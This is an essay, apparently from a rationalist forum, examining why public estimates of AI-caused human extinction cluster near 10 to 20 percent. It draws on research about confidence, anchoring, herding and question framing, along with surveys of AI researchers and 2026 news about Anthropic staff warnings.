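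Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, ran a series of experiments that may explain the difference. Participants judged a confident person and a cautious one, who expressed themselves either in words or through cues like posture and tone of voice. Confidence helped at first in both cases. Once participants learned that the person had performed badly, they preferred the cautious person if the confidence had been stated in words, but still preferred the confident one if it had shown only in manner. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability, since a confident manner doesn't commit anyone to a specific level of certainty. The advantage disappeared when the confident manner was clearly about a claim that participants could check.

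Someone who gives a p(doom) with no deadline and no definition of doom can deny having been wrong almost as easily as someone who only sounded confident, even though giving an explicit number should make it risky to exaggerate. A person who wants the benefits of boldness without the risk could therefore give an extreme estimate and leave the details vague, so none of this favours a middle estimate such as 15 percent.

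### An unsure manner and an uncertain number

People may dislike hesitant advisers without disliking uncertain advice. For *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) ran 11 studies in which 4,806 participants received advice about an uncertain event, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind those who gave a range or a probability, or who said that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, more participants chose the one who gave uncertain advice. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, the one exception was that people disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

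In a later and much larger set of experiments, *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, the same researchers (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) asked 17,615 people to predict things like sports scores and Covid deaths, then showed them a forecast. In one version, some participants read that a statistical model predicted two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75 percent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people were more inclined to follow the forecast that came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. This may be because people can tell from a range when their own guess is unreasonable.

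These results suggest that speakers lose little by admitting uncertainty if they do it with numbers and a steady voice. They are hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's experiments, where students preferred the more extreme of two sets of probabilities. The later results come mainly from forecasts by statistical models, and only two of the 12 studies used a human adviser. People may expect a model to give a range but a human expert to know the answer.

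When Lohre (2020) surveyed 221 people about leaders facing a difficult choice, most wanted the leader to report uncertainty honestly, but a large minority wanted the leader to appear confident. Even those who approve of honesty may follow the confident leader, because what people say about an adviser is only a rough guide to how much they listen. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, the correlation between an adviser's credibility rating and actual influence was only 0.20.

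Gaertig and Simmons found that audiences accept uncertain advice given as a range but mark down advisers who voice doubt about their own advice. Geoffrey Hinton does both when he gives a range of 10 to 20 percent and calls it a wild guess. He is still probably the most quoted person on the subject, and his Nobel Prize may make up for his hesitation.

### Which estimate of doom is the cautious one?

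It isn't obvious how to apply these experiments to p(doom). The least confident answer to a yes-or-no question is 50 percent. Someone who says 15 percent is 85 percent confident that there will be no catastrophe, which is as bold as saying 85 percent. Yann LeCun's estimate of under 0.01 percent is at least as bold as Roman Yampolskiy's of 99.99 percent. If audiences rewarded boldness in this sense, estimates would collect near 0 and 100, and if they rewarded caution, near 50, so neither would produce a cluster between 10 and 20.

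A middle estimate of p(doom) probably looks moderate only to people who know the other estimates. Someone who has always assumed that humanity will survive will find 15 percent shocking, while someone who follows the debate will notice that it falls between LeCun's figure and Yampolskiy's. So if audiences reward middle estimates, the reward must come mainly from people in or near the field.

Most of the advice in these experiments was also emotionally neutral, such as estimates of a stranger's weight. Stavrova and Evans point out that research on advice had not considered whether a forecast was good or bad news, although people tend to trust information that suits their hopes. A confident forecast of extinction might therefore be less persuasive than a confident forecast about a stock. It might also get far more attention, which these experiments didn't measure.

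### Would people trained in calibration judge differently?

LessWrong members who admire good calibration might be suspicious of the confidence that impresses students. The closest evidence comes from *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025), which used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. People who did badly on the test tended to think that a very confident forecaster was an expert, while people who did well tended to see the same confidence as a sign of incompetence, unless the situation suggested that certainty was justified.

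Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters looked more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A forecaster could even gain by being less confident on average, as long as the confidence varied more. This is a sensible way to judge, since someone who is 95 percent sure of everything probably isn't paying attention to how the predictions differ. But an audience can't judge this way if it hears only one number from a speaker, which is usually the case with p(doom).

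If LessWrong members resemble the people who did well on the test, a speaker who said 99 percent would lose credibility with them, and one who said 15 percent might gain some. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy demanding mental work liked the overconfident adviser more than other students did. Both findings could be right, because enjoying hard thinking isn't the same as catching one's own mistakes. The exception for situations that justify certainty also matters, because someone already convinced by the case for doom may think 95 percent is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky has remained influential on LessWrong with an estimate at least that high.

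None of these experimenters tested people trained in calibration or asked about the end of humanity. An experiment could give such people the same argument about AI with an estimate of 1, 15 or 90 percent attached, and see whom they trusted. Without it, the idea that this community rewards middle estimates rests mostly on its members' reports.

### What speakers say about the pressure on them

Professional advisers often seem to expect to be penalized for hedging. Gaertig and Simmons's 2023 review of earlier work describes research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they think it will benefit them or that admitting uncertainty will hurt them. *Overconfidence Looks Good*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, warned readers that correcting their own overconfidence could make them look less impressive. LessWrong grew out of that blog, so its calibration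 norm began among people who knew that following it might hurt their image.

People in the AI debate describe pressure in both directions. One commenter on LessWrong wrote that doom seemed more likely than safety, but felt too uncertain and too humble to say 99 percent, or even 90. The commenter had softened a high number but still thought doom more likely than not, and was baffled that anyone could start from the opposite view and use humility to arrive at 10 or 20 percent. Humility can lower a pessimist's estimate substantially and still leave it above the middle range. Going from 99 to 90 percent is as big a change in log odds as going from 50 to about 8.

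Nuño Sempere felt pressure to give a higher estimate. He noticed that people often raised their estimates after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI safety researchers live, and suspected that social forces were part of the reason. People who move there also hear more arguments and meet more of the people building AI, and many move because they are already worried.

One of Sempere's critics had a similar experience but interpreted it differently. This person at first found the idea of machines overthrowing humanity very strange, and needed time and sympathetic friends to take it seriously. Sempere saw pressure to believe in the danger, but the same friends could also relieve pressure to dismiss it. A rise in someone's estimate after they move to California doesn't show which effect mattered more.

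Listeners who discount high estimates may give pessimists a reason to exaggerate. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, described partly deferring to AI experts with high estimates, then marking the result down to around 5 percent because of worries like Sempere's, and recognized that this could encourage the experts to state ever higher numbers. For example, suppose a listener at 1 percent always moves halfway toward the speaker in log odds. A speaker who believes 50 percent and wants the listener to believe it too would have to say 99 percent. Another member accepted that the incentive might exist but didn't see people acting on it.

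A person can also feel pressure without an audience. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers admits that he had avoided thinking about the subject because of the responsibilities it might bring. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30 percent chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. A person with a low or vague estimate feels less obliged to act.

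Yudkowsky has complained that people exchange p(doom)s like astrological signs. People can use a stranger's p(doom) to tell which camp they belong to. One LessWrong commenter objected that people with low estimates often say that anyone with a high one should be ignored, and vice versa. If that is common, a middle estimate is attractive because it gives neither side that reason to ignore someone.

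If people stopped listening to anyone whose odds of doom differed from theirs by more than a factor of 20, a sceptic at 1 percent would listen to estimates up to about 17 percent, and a worried researcher at 50 percent would listen to estimates down to about 5 percent. Only a speaker between about 5 and 17 percent would be heard by both. If they tolerated only a factor of 10, the speaker would have to be at about 9 percent. These limits are invented, but they show how a middle estimate could help a speaker keep more listeners even if nobody admired caution. Even under the looser limit, though, someone at 95 percent wouldn't listen to anyone below about 49 percent.

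This is a reason to state a middle number, but not evidence that anyone has done so. It also holds only if speakers want to reach everyone. Someone who raises money from worried donors or sells books to sceptics may do better by pleasing one side.

### Soares on courage

Nate Soares thinks that people who worry about AI hide too much of their concern. In a 2025 LessWrong post, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged them to say what they believed, including those who work in policy and feel they have to sound moderate. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner and will feel embarrassed if the speaker treats extinction as an embarrassing belief. Speakers who treat it as an ordinary, sensible concern, he thought, will usually get a serious hearing.

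If Soares is right, speakers hold back because they mistakenly expect a penalty. That is consistent with the experiments in which people disliked an unsure manner more than an uncertain number. His view also implies that courage needn't lead people to give higher estimates. A person who believes 10 percent could say so without apology and add that a 10 percent chance of everyone dying is intolerable. However, Soares's evidence comes largely from his own conversations, and people who agree to talk to him about AI are probably more open to his views than most. Those who were put off may never have told him.

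His book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out that September and tested the approach in public. It argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Several reviewers objected to its certainty. Sigal Samuel's Vox review, for example, called the book's claim a worldview and not an argument.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the general objection in the book's introduction, where they separate easy predictions from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. Similarly, they claim to know how a race to superintelligence ends, but not when or by what route. Their title is also conditional. They think people could still decide not to build superintelligence, so their confidence about what would follow if it were built isn't a forecast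 that humanity is doomed.

The reply works only if superintelligence is like the ice, with nearly every path leading to the same result. Critics think some paths lead to other results, for example because developers may learn from weaker systems before building dangerous ones. This disagreement is about AI, so a norm against sounding certain can't settle it.

The book's certainty didn't keep it from becoming a bestseller. Gowers avoided it for some time, then read it within 24 hours and thought it better than he had expected, partly because reviews had lowered his expectations. His reaction suggests that hostile reviews can make some readers think less of an author before they open the book, but that a reader can come to respect a bold argument without accepting all of it.

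Certainty can also appeal to funders, because it can make an organisation stand out in a field where most estimates are moderate. In his own review, Scott Alexander recalled asking the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, why he should recommend it for a grant over better-connected groups. The answer was "moral clarity". Alexander described most people in AI safety, including himself, as unsure, with estimates of perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent, and guessed that the institute's estimate was 95 to 99 percent.

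### A moderate number reaches the public

The reaction to Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 showed how differently insiders and outsiders can interpret the same estimate. Coxon had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that people at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

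Two people still at Anthropic supported him. Besides giving his figure of over 10 percent, Evan Hubinger said the company had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence aligned with human interests. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team there, gave no number but wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

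Hubinger's estimate of at least 10 percent within ten years was unremarkable inside the field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, who typically gave 5 percent for extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of AI. Hubinger's estimate was more alarming than either because it was a minimum and covered only ten years, but that minimum is well below the 25 percent that safety leaders typically gave in the 2026 summit poll. Gowers remarks that even 30 percent within five years isn't an extreme position in some circles.

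Outside the field, Hubinger's post caused an uproar. Axios reported that many people saw it as either a disastrous slip or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The writer Cal Newport responded with an essay headed *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, which recast the forecast as a threat. Hubinger may have thought he was being candid and fairly restrained, but people who had never heard of p(doom) compared his number with the risks they accept from other companies, rather than with estimates of 50 or 95 percent.

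Some of the suspicion was about motive. Critics had long said that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful, or to invite rules that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon could answer part of this criticism. He told Axios that he had quit before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) says that the first were only two months from vesting. Giving up that money makes his warning more believable because it suggests he was probably sincere, though he could still be wrong about the risk. Hubinger and Marks had not given up their jobs, so this evidence of sincerity doesn't apply to them.

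The episode also offers some evidence that speakers tone down what they say. If Coxon is right that senior people tone down their fears for the press, and Marks is right that they are more worried than their juniors, the public hears the mildest language from the people who are most worried. But Anthropic's chief executive had already said 25 percent in public, a figure likely to attract attention. Coxon also described how people phrase their concerns, and someone can soften their phrasing without changing their estimate.

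Other people softened the researchers' warning. Scribner, explaining the dispute in Axios, wrote that the researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity, a phrase that fits both a 10 percent chance and one in a billion. Paul Christiano had once given separate percentages for several kinds of AI disaster. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that he now spoke of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. A sceptic and a pessimist could both accept that phrase, which makes it safer to use than any number.

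If researchers are socially rewarded for saying 10 percent, the reward doesn't seem to come from the general public. An estimate that sounds reasonable to a researcher's colleagues can appall everyone else, and those colleagues might think it careless to give an estimate that would reassure the public.

### Do climate scientists avoid drama?

Climate science has had a similar argument for longer, with better evidence. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They thought the scientists more often underestimated the effects of warming than exaggerated them, despite critics' accusations of alarmism. They blamed scientific values, including restraint, scepticism and moderation. A scientist who makes an alarming prediction seems to violate those values even if the evidence supports it.

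Sea level was one of their main examples. It had risen by about 3.3 millimetres a year since 1993, while the best estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had been less than 2. The IPCC's 2007 report also left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its main projections for 2100, because scientists couldn't agree on how to model them. The published range therefore looked more reassuring than the views of many of the experts.

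That example has another explanation. Scientists can leave something out because nobody can model it yet, rather than because it sounds frightening, and either omission makes the forecast milder. Other errors have gone the opposite way. The IPCC once wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and its 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model runs had shown more surface warming between 1998 and 2012 than took place. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 older projections of global temperature and found 14 consistent with what happened, after allowing for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. Scientists may well have avoided drama on some questions, such as ice sheets, but not on global temperature.

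Researchers could settle much of this by waiting and measuring, which they can't do for p(doom), but the comparison still shows how a preference for restraint would affect estimates. That preference could lead a researcher who privately believes 50 percent to say 15 percent in public. But a sceptic who believes 1 percent already has an undramatic number and would need some other reason to raise it to 10 percent.

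## How do other people's numbers and the wording of the question shape an estimate?

Most people who state a p(doom) have already heard somebody else's. That number can influence their own without their noticing, or they can move toward it because they don't want theirs to stand out. People also answer differently depending on whether the question uses percentages, odds or a list of outcomes.

### Anchoring

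Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move toward a number they have just seen, even when they have no reason to heed it. In the classic demonstration, from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), volunteers watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage itself. The median estimate was 25 percent in the group that saw 10 and 45 percent in the group that saw 65. Paying volunteers for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

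People can also anchor on a number they have produced themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in rising order. The median guess was 2,250 for the falling order and 512 for the rising order, and the right answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little.

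The same habit distorts guesses about chains of events. Most people would rather bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red than on drawing one from a bag that is half red, although the first bet wins only 48 percent of the time. People who picture doom as a chain of likely steps and guess the overall probability will therefore tend to guess too high, while those who picture many separate, unlikely routes to doom will tend to guess too low. Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, which makes long chains look too improbable, applies to people who write down the steps and multiply their probabilities.

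Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, retested anchoring as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. They told people something true but unhelpful, such as that Chicago has more than 200,000 inhabitants or that it has fewer than 5 million, and then asked them to estimate the actual number.

| Quantity | Low anchor | Average estimate | High anchor | Average estimate |
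|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | over 100 | 3,200 | under 50,000 | 26,700 |
| Population of Chicago | over 200,000 | 1.03 million | under 5 million | 3.00 million |
| Height of Mount Everest | over 2,000 feet | 11,800 feet | under 45,500 feet | 34,500 feet |
| San Francisco to New York | over 1,500 miles | 2,850 miles | under 6,000 miles | 3,990 miles |

Klein and colleagues found a statistically significant anchoring effect for all four questions in all 36 samples. The anchor changed the average estimate of births by a factor of eight, but the average estimate of distance by a factor of only 1.4. Many people know roughly how wide America is, but few know even roughly how many babies are born there in a day. P(doom) is more like the number of births, so a number heard beforehand could have a large effect on people's estimates of it.

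*Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a LessWrong post that reviews the replications, concludes that anchoring is robust when people could take the anchor as informative but fragile when the anchor is obviously irrelevant. In two experiments, researchers rolled dice in front of participants before asking them to price something, and found no anchoring. In the comments, one reader remembered a forecasting workshop where about a dozen people estimated a probability with the help of the internet. Half of the answer sheets had a large number in the corner and half had a small one, and the two groups' averages differed by roughly a factor of ten. Another reader pointed out that a large replication of a similar experiment had found no effect.

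Someone who hears Hinton's range and moves toward it may be deferring to him on purpose, which can be reasonable because an expert's p(doom), unlike a random number, can carry information. Deference and anchoring look the same from outside, but a person who deferred should move back on learning that the expert never gave the number, while an anchored person may not.

### Herding and standing apart

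Anchoring is unintentional, but people herd because it benefits them. In 1990 the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published a model of managers who copy one another's investments to protect their reputations. Neither the managers nor their employers know which managers are able. Able managers receive the same real information, so they tend to reach the same conclusion, while the rest receive only noise. One manager decides, then another, and employers later judge them by the results and by whether they agreed.

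A simplified version, in which the audience never learns the outcome, fits p(doom) better. Suppose two forecasters each have a 50 percent chance of being able. Able forecasters all read the evidence the same way, as showing either high risk or low risk, while anyone else's reading is a coin toss. If both report honestly, they agree 62.5 percent of the time. The audience should raise its estimate of the chance that the second speaker is able from 50 to 60 percent if they agree, and lower it to 33 percent if they disagree. So a forecaster who reads the risk as low after a colleague has called it high looks more able by calling it high too.

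The audience may realise that the later speaker would copy anyway, in which case agreement earns no credit. The later speaker still copies because disagreement looks bad. In Scharfstein and Stein's full model, where the audience does see results, failing together also gives managers some protection. The same information can mislead all the able managers, so a shared mistake is weaker evidence of incompetence than one made alone.

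Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed in 2006 how concern for reputation affects a numerical forecast. Suppose everybody expects the economy to grow by 2 percent, and one forecaster's research points to 4. A forecaster who trusts both equally believes 3 percent. If they say 3, an audience that expects honesty will infer that the research pointed to 4. But the forecaster thinks growth will probably be near 3, and wants people to believe, once the result is known, that the research had pointed there. An honest forecaster whose research pointed to 3 would say 2.5, so this forecaster says 2.5 too, which is halfway between their actual estimate and what everybody already expected.

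Audiences can learn to expect this shading and stop believing precise numbers. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, forecasters can then convey only rough categories. Similarly, 10 percent may have become the customary p(doom) for saying "low, but high enough to worry about". The comparison is loose because forecasters in the model shade their numbers knowing that everyone will see the outcome. Nobody will check a p(doom) that way, so any pressure to shade it must come mostly from agreement with other people, as in the example with two forecasters.

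Contests for the most accurate forecast reverse this incentive, as in the earlier example of eleven forecasters competing for one prize. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's version, the forecaster would give the research more weight and say more than 3 percent. Which incentive is stronger seems to depend on how forecasters earn their living. In a 1999 study of twenty years of forecasts of American growth, David Laster and two colleagues found that forecasters departed most from the consensus in the industries where publicity mattered most to their pay. Harrison Hong and two colleagues found in 2000 that, compared with experienced stock analysts, inexperienced ones stayed closer to the consensus and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even allowing for accuracy.

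By analogy, a junior researcher looking for work in a small field has more reason to herd than an author promoting a book or a Nobel-winning scientist. Lists of public figures can't show whether this is true, because they include hardly any junior researchers. Herding also doesn't explain why estimates would cluster at 10 to 20 percent in particular, since people herd toward the earliest estimates, which could just as easily have been 2 percent or 60 percent.

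### What happens when people see one another's answers

In 2011, Jan Lorenz and three colleagues tested social influence by asking 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, they saw everyone's answers for some questions, only the average for others, and nothing for the rest. When students saw other people's answers, their own became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group's combined answer got no closer to the truth.

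The psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the data and objected that individual students had become more accurate after seeing the others' answers, because those who were badly wrong moved toward the rest. Even so, a poll of the whole group was no more accurate than before, and the narrower spread made it look more reliable than it was.

Later experiments by Joshua Becker and two colleagues, published in 2017, suggest that it matters who influences whom. In networks where everyone had equal influence, the group's average improved because people with poor answers tended to revise them more. Where one person sat at the centre, the average moved toward that person's answer, whether it was good or bad. The public argument about AI resembles the second kind of network, since reporters repeatedly quote the same few people. Its questions also lack known answers, so we have no particular reason to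 expect the people with the worst estimates to revise the most.

### Four people who keep averaging

Repeated averaging can make estimates cluster without any new evidence. For example, four people might put the risk at 1, 5, 50 and 80 percent. Each hears the other estimates and moves halfway to the group's average in log odds, which is about 18 percent. They later meet again and do the same with the new estimates.

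| Start | After one round | After two rounds | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 9% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| 50% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| 80% | 48% | 31% | 20% |

One round of adjusting to the others' estimates is easy to defend, since each person is taking account of three other judgements. In the next round they count the same judgements again, although nobody has learned anything new. They are mistakenly treating all-things-considered estimates as independent impressions. A newcomer who arrives after two rounds hears figures from 9 to 31 percent and may conclude that four people have looked into the matter and roughly agree. The highest and lowest odds differed by a factor of almost 400 at the start and now differ by a factor of less than 5.

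Averaging explains why the four end up close together, but where they end up depends on which estimates are averaged. If the person at 1 percent had started at 0.01 percent, the group would gather near 6 percent. If that person had not taken part, the other three would gather near 37 percent. So averaging produces a cluster at 10 to 20 percent only if the people who talk to one another include sceptics and pessimists in about the right proportion.

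### Where a shared 10 percent could have come from

Several well-known numbers could have served as anchors or rallying points.

| Date | Number | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 1 in 10 | Toby Ord's estimate of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years |
| March 2023 | "10 percent or greater" | headlines and talks about AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers |
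| June 2024 | 10 to 20% | Hinton's estimate after weighing other people's opinions |
| September 2025 | 25% | Amodei's chance that things go "really, really badly" |
| September 2026 | over 10% | Hubinger's chance of human extinction within a decade |

Ord warned in *The Precipice* that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, so his AI estimate could be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. At least one expert adopted his AI estimate anyway. Ezra Karger, who followed the arguments in the XPT as they happened, told Rodriguez and Harris that some experts defended a forecast by citing Ord's book. A superforecaster would answer that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

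In March 2023 Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that more than 700 researchers had been surveyed about AI risk, and that half had given at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similar. But most of the respondents never saw that question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2022 median of 10 percent, which became famous, came from 162 people who answered a question about losing control of AI. The median was 5 percent among another 149 people, who answered a more general question.

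Interviewers can also supply an anchor. In December 2024 a BBC radio presenter asked Hinton whether he had changed his mind about a one in ten chance of an AI apocalypse. He answered "Not really" and gave 10 to 20 percent. The one in ten was his own earlier figure, so he may have been consistent, but the question still gave him a number. Readers who first learned of the subject from Axios in September 2026 saw "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher" in the opening lines, before they could form their own view.

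People also repeat a number while changing the event it refers to. Amodei told Axios there was a 25 percent chance that things would go really, really badly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes that figure as his estimate of human extinction within the next few decades. A reader who adopts the figure from the paper will be using a number that Amodei gave for a different event.

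### Influence or coincidence?

When people give estimates close to famous ones, that doesn't prove influence, since they may have reached 10 percent independently. Researchers could settle part of the question by telling some people that a respected scientist's estimate is 1 percent, others that it is 10, and others that it is 50, then asking everyone for their own. If the groups' answers differed, the number they were told must have caused the difference. If the researchers then admitted that they had invented the number, they could also see whose estimates moved back.

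Without an experiment, the best clues are copied mistakes and changes over time. Someone who repeats the claim about 700 researchers clearly got the 10 percent figure from the publicity, not the survey. If people shift their estimates toward public numbers, the spread of estimates should narrow after those numbers become famous.

AI Impacts' surveys offer a rough test of whether researchers herd toward a famous number. Between the 2022 survey and the one in autumn 2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Hinton left Google, and the claim about 10 percent reached a mass audience. If researchers had started herding toward that number, the spread of their answers should have narrowed. According to Grace and colleagues, the middle half of answers spanned 19 percentage points in both years for the general question, and 29 points in both years for the question about losing control. The medians also stayed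 the same, at 5 and 10 percent.

The test is imperfect because the later survey drew on more conferences and took place before Hinton's range became well known. But herding also requires people to know what others estimate, and many AI researchers may not. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far they disagreed with the typical researcher about when machines would outperform humans at every task. Only 10 percent thought they disagreed a lot, although the actual forecasts varied widely. Public figures, who read one another's estimates in the same articles, are much better placed to herd than these researchers.

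### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Most people give a round number for their p(doom) unless they have calculated it, and there are few round numbers to choose from at the low end. If the only acceptable answers were 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent, and everyone picked the nearest, then every belief between 7.5 and 35 percent would be reported as 10 or 20. That would create a cluster in the middle range and help to explain why hardly any public figure gives an estimate between 20 and 50. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because people sometimes say 25 or 30, as many of the safety leaders did in the 2026 poll.

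Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than to give a probability. They found more answers of 50 percent when people had to come up with a number themselves than when they could mark one on a printed scale. An interviewer who asks for a p(doom) is also asking people to come up with a number themselves.

When people answer 50 percent because they have no idea, their answers fall outside the middle range but can still bring the average into it. If four in five respondents say 5 percent and the rest say 50 for this reason, the mean is 14 percent. The mean in the 2023 survey was close to that, at 14.4 percent, though nobody knows how many of those researchers used 50 in this way.

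Among people who follow the AI debate, "10 percent" may have become a way of saying "I don't know", as "fifty-fifty" is elsewhere. They know that answering 50 percent would place them with the pessimists, and 1 percent with the sceptics, so someone who has no idea but wants to sound worried might choose 10. This would fit Axios' remark that the figure can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but it is a guess until somebody asks people what they mean by it.

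### How the question divides the possibilities

Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that the probabilities people give depend on how a question divides the possible outcomes. They suggested that people start by giving each listed outcome the same chance, then adjust for what they know, but not far enough. A question with two outcomes, doom and no doom, would start people at 50 percent for each, while one with five would start them at 20 percent. The effect was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

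The 2023 survey of AI authors comes close to a test of how wording affects estimates. One question asked respondents to divide 100 percent among several outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad was 9 percent. Each respondent also answered one of three questions that asked only about extinction or similar disempowerment, and the means for those questions were much higher.

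| What the question asked about | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

If anything, the question with several outcomes should have drawn higher answers, because respondents had to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction. Its mean was lower, as Fox and Clemen's account predicts. The medians differed less, so the gap in means comes mainly from people with higher estimates.

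Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one case of the second. Yet the people who answered the question about losing control gave a higher mean and a median twice as high, and the same thing happened in 2022. Naming a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

People's preference for round numbers exaggerates the gap between the medians. Across the three questions, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent ranged from 41.2 to 51.4 percent. Once that share passes half, the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent, because few people choose a number in between. At most about one respondent in ten had to answer differently for the median to double.

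Wording also affects forecasts of timing, and therefore any p(doom) with a deadline. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at every task. Their combined answer was 17 years away, while the answers of others, who gave probabilities for fixed dates, implied 34 years. When the question asked about automating all occupations rather than all tasks, the combined forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2116 instead of 2047. A researcher relying on the later date could reasonably give a far lower chance of catastrophe by 2050.

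### From 2 percent to one in 30 million

The most dramatic evidence on format comes from a public survey that Karger and his colleagues ran alongside the XPT. They recruited several hundred people online and asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The typical answers were 2 percent for extinction caused by AI and 5 percent for extinction from any cause. Both fell between the superforecasters' answers and the experts'.

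The researchers then gave the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with the actual odds of each and asked again. The median estimate was now one in 30 million for extinction caused by AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause, Karger told Rodriguez and Harris. The AI estimate had fallen by a factor of 600,000. In log odds, that is about as large a change as a rise from 2 percent to 99.99 percent.

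Karger suspects that people who give a small percentage often can't tell 2 percent from one in 300,000. AGB's remark about basis points suggests that thinking in percentages may make this worse. Karger cites Lina Khan, who told a New York Times podcast that she was an optimist about AI and leaned toward a low estimate. When the interviewer asked whether she meant zero, she said no and gave about 15 percent. On a list of public estimates, that number makes Khan look moderately worried, though she seems to have meant that she wasn't very worried.

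The lower numbers are no more trustworthy, because the researchers also supplied anchors, and very low ones. When they removed the lowest odds from the list and asked again, several people chose the lowest remaining odds. These respondents may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. An estimate of one in 30 million could reflect the researchers' choice of examples as much as anyone's view of AI.

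Nobody had tried the same exercise on superforecasters or AI experts when Karger described it in 2024. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers' training with numbers might partly protect them, and note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Someone who has studied the subject for years is unlikely to drop from 10 percent to one in 30 million after reading about lightning strikes, but a person who has never thought about it and says "maybe 10 percent" could have given almost any small number under a different format. The effect matters most for low estimates, which the percentage scale can raise toward the middle range without any pressure from other people.

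### Asking machines instead

AI systems now make these forecasts too, and their answers also seem to depend on how the question is worded. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which takes the median forecast of four leading AI models. Each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with a short justification (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The models estimate the chance that, by a given date, AI will be the proximate cause of an event that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population.

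| Deadline | AIRO median, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

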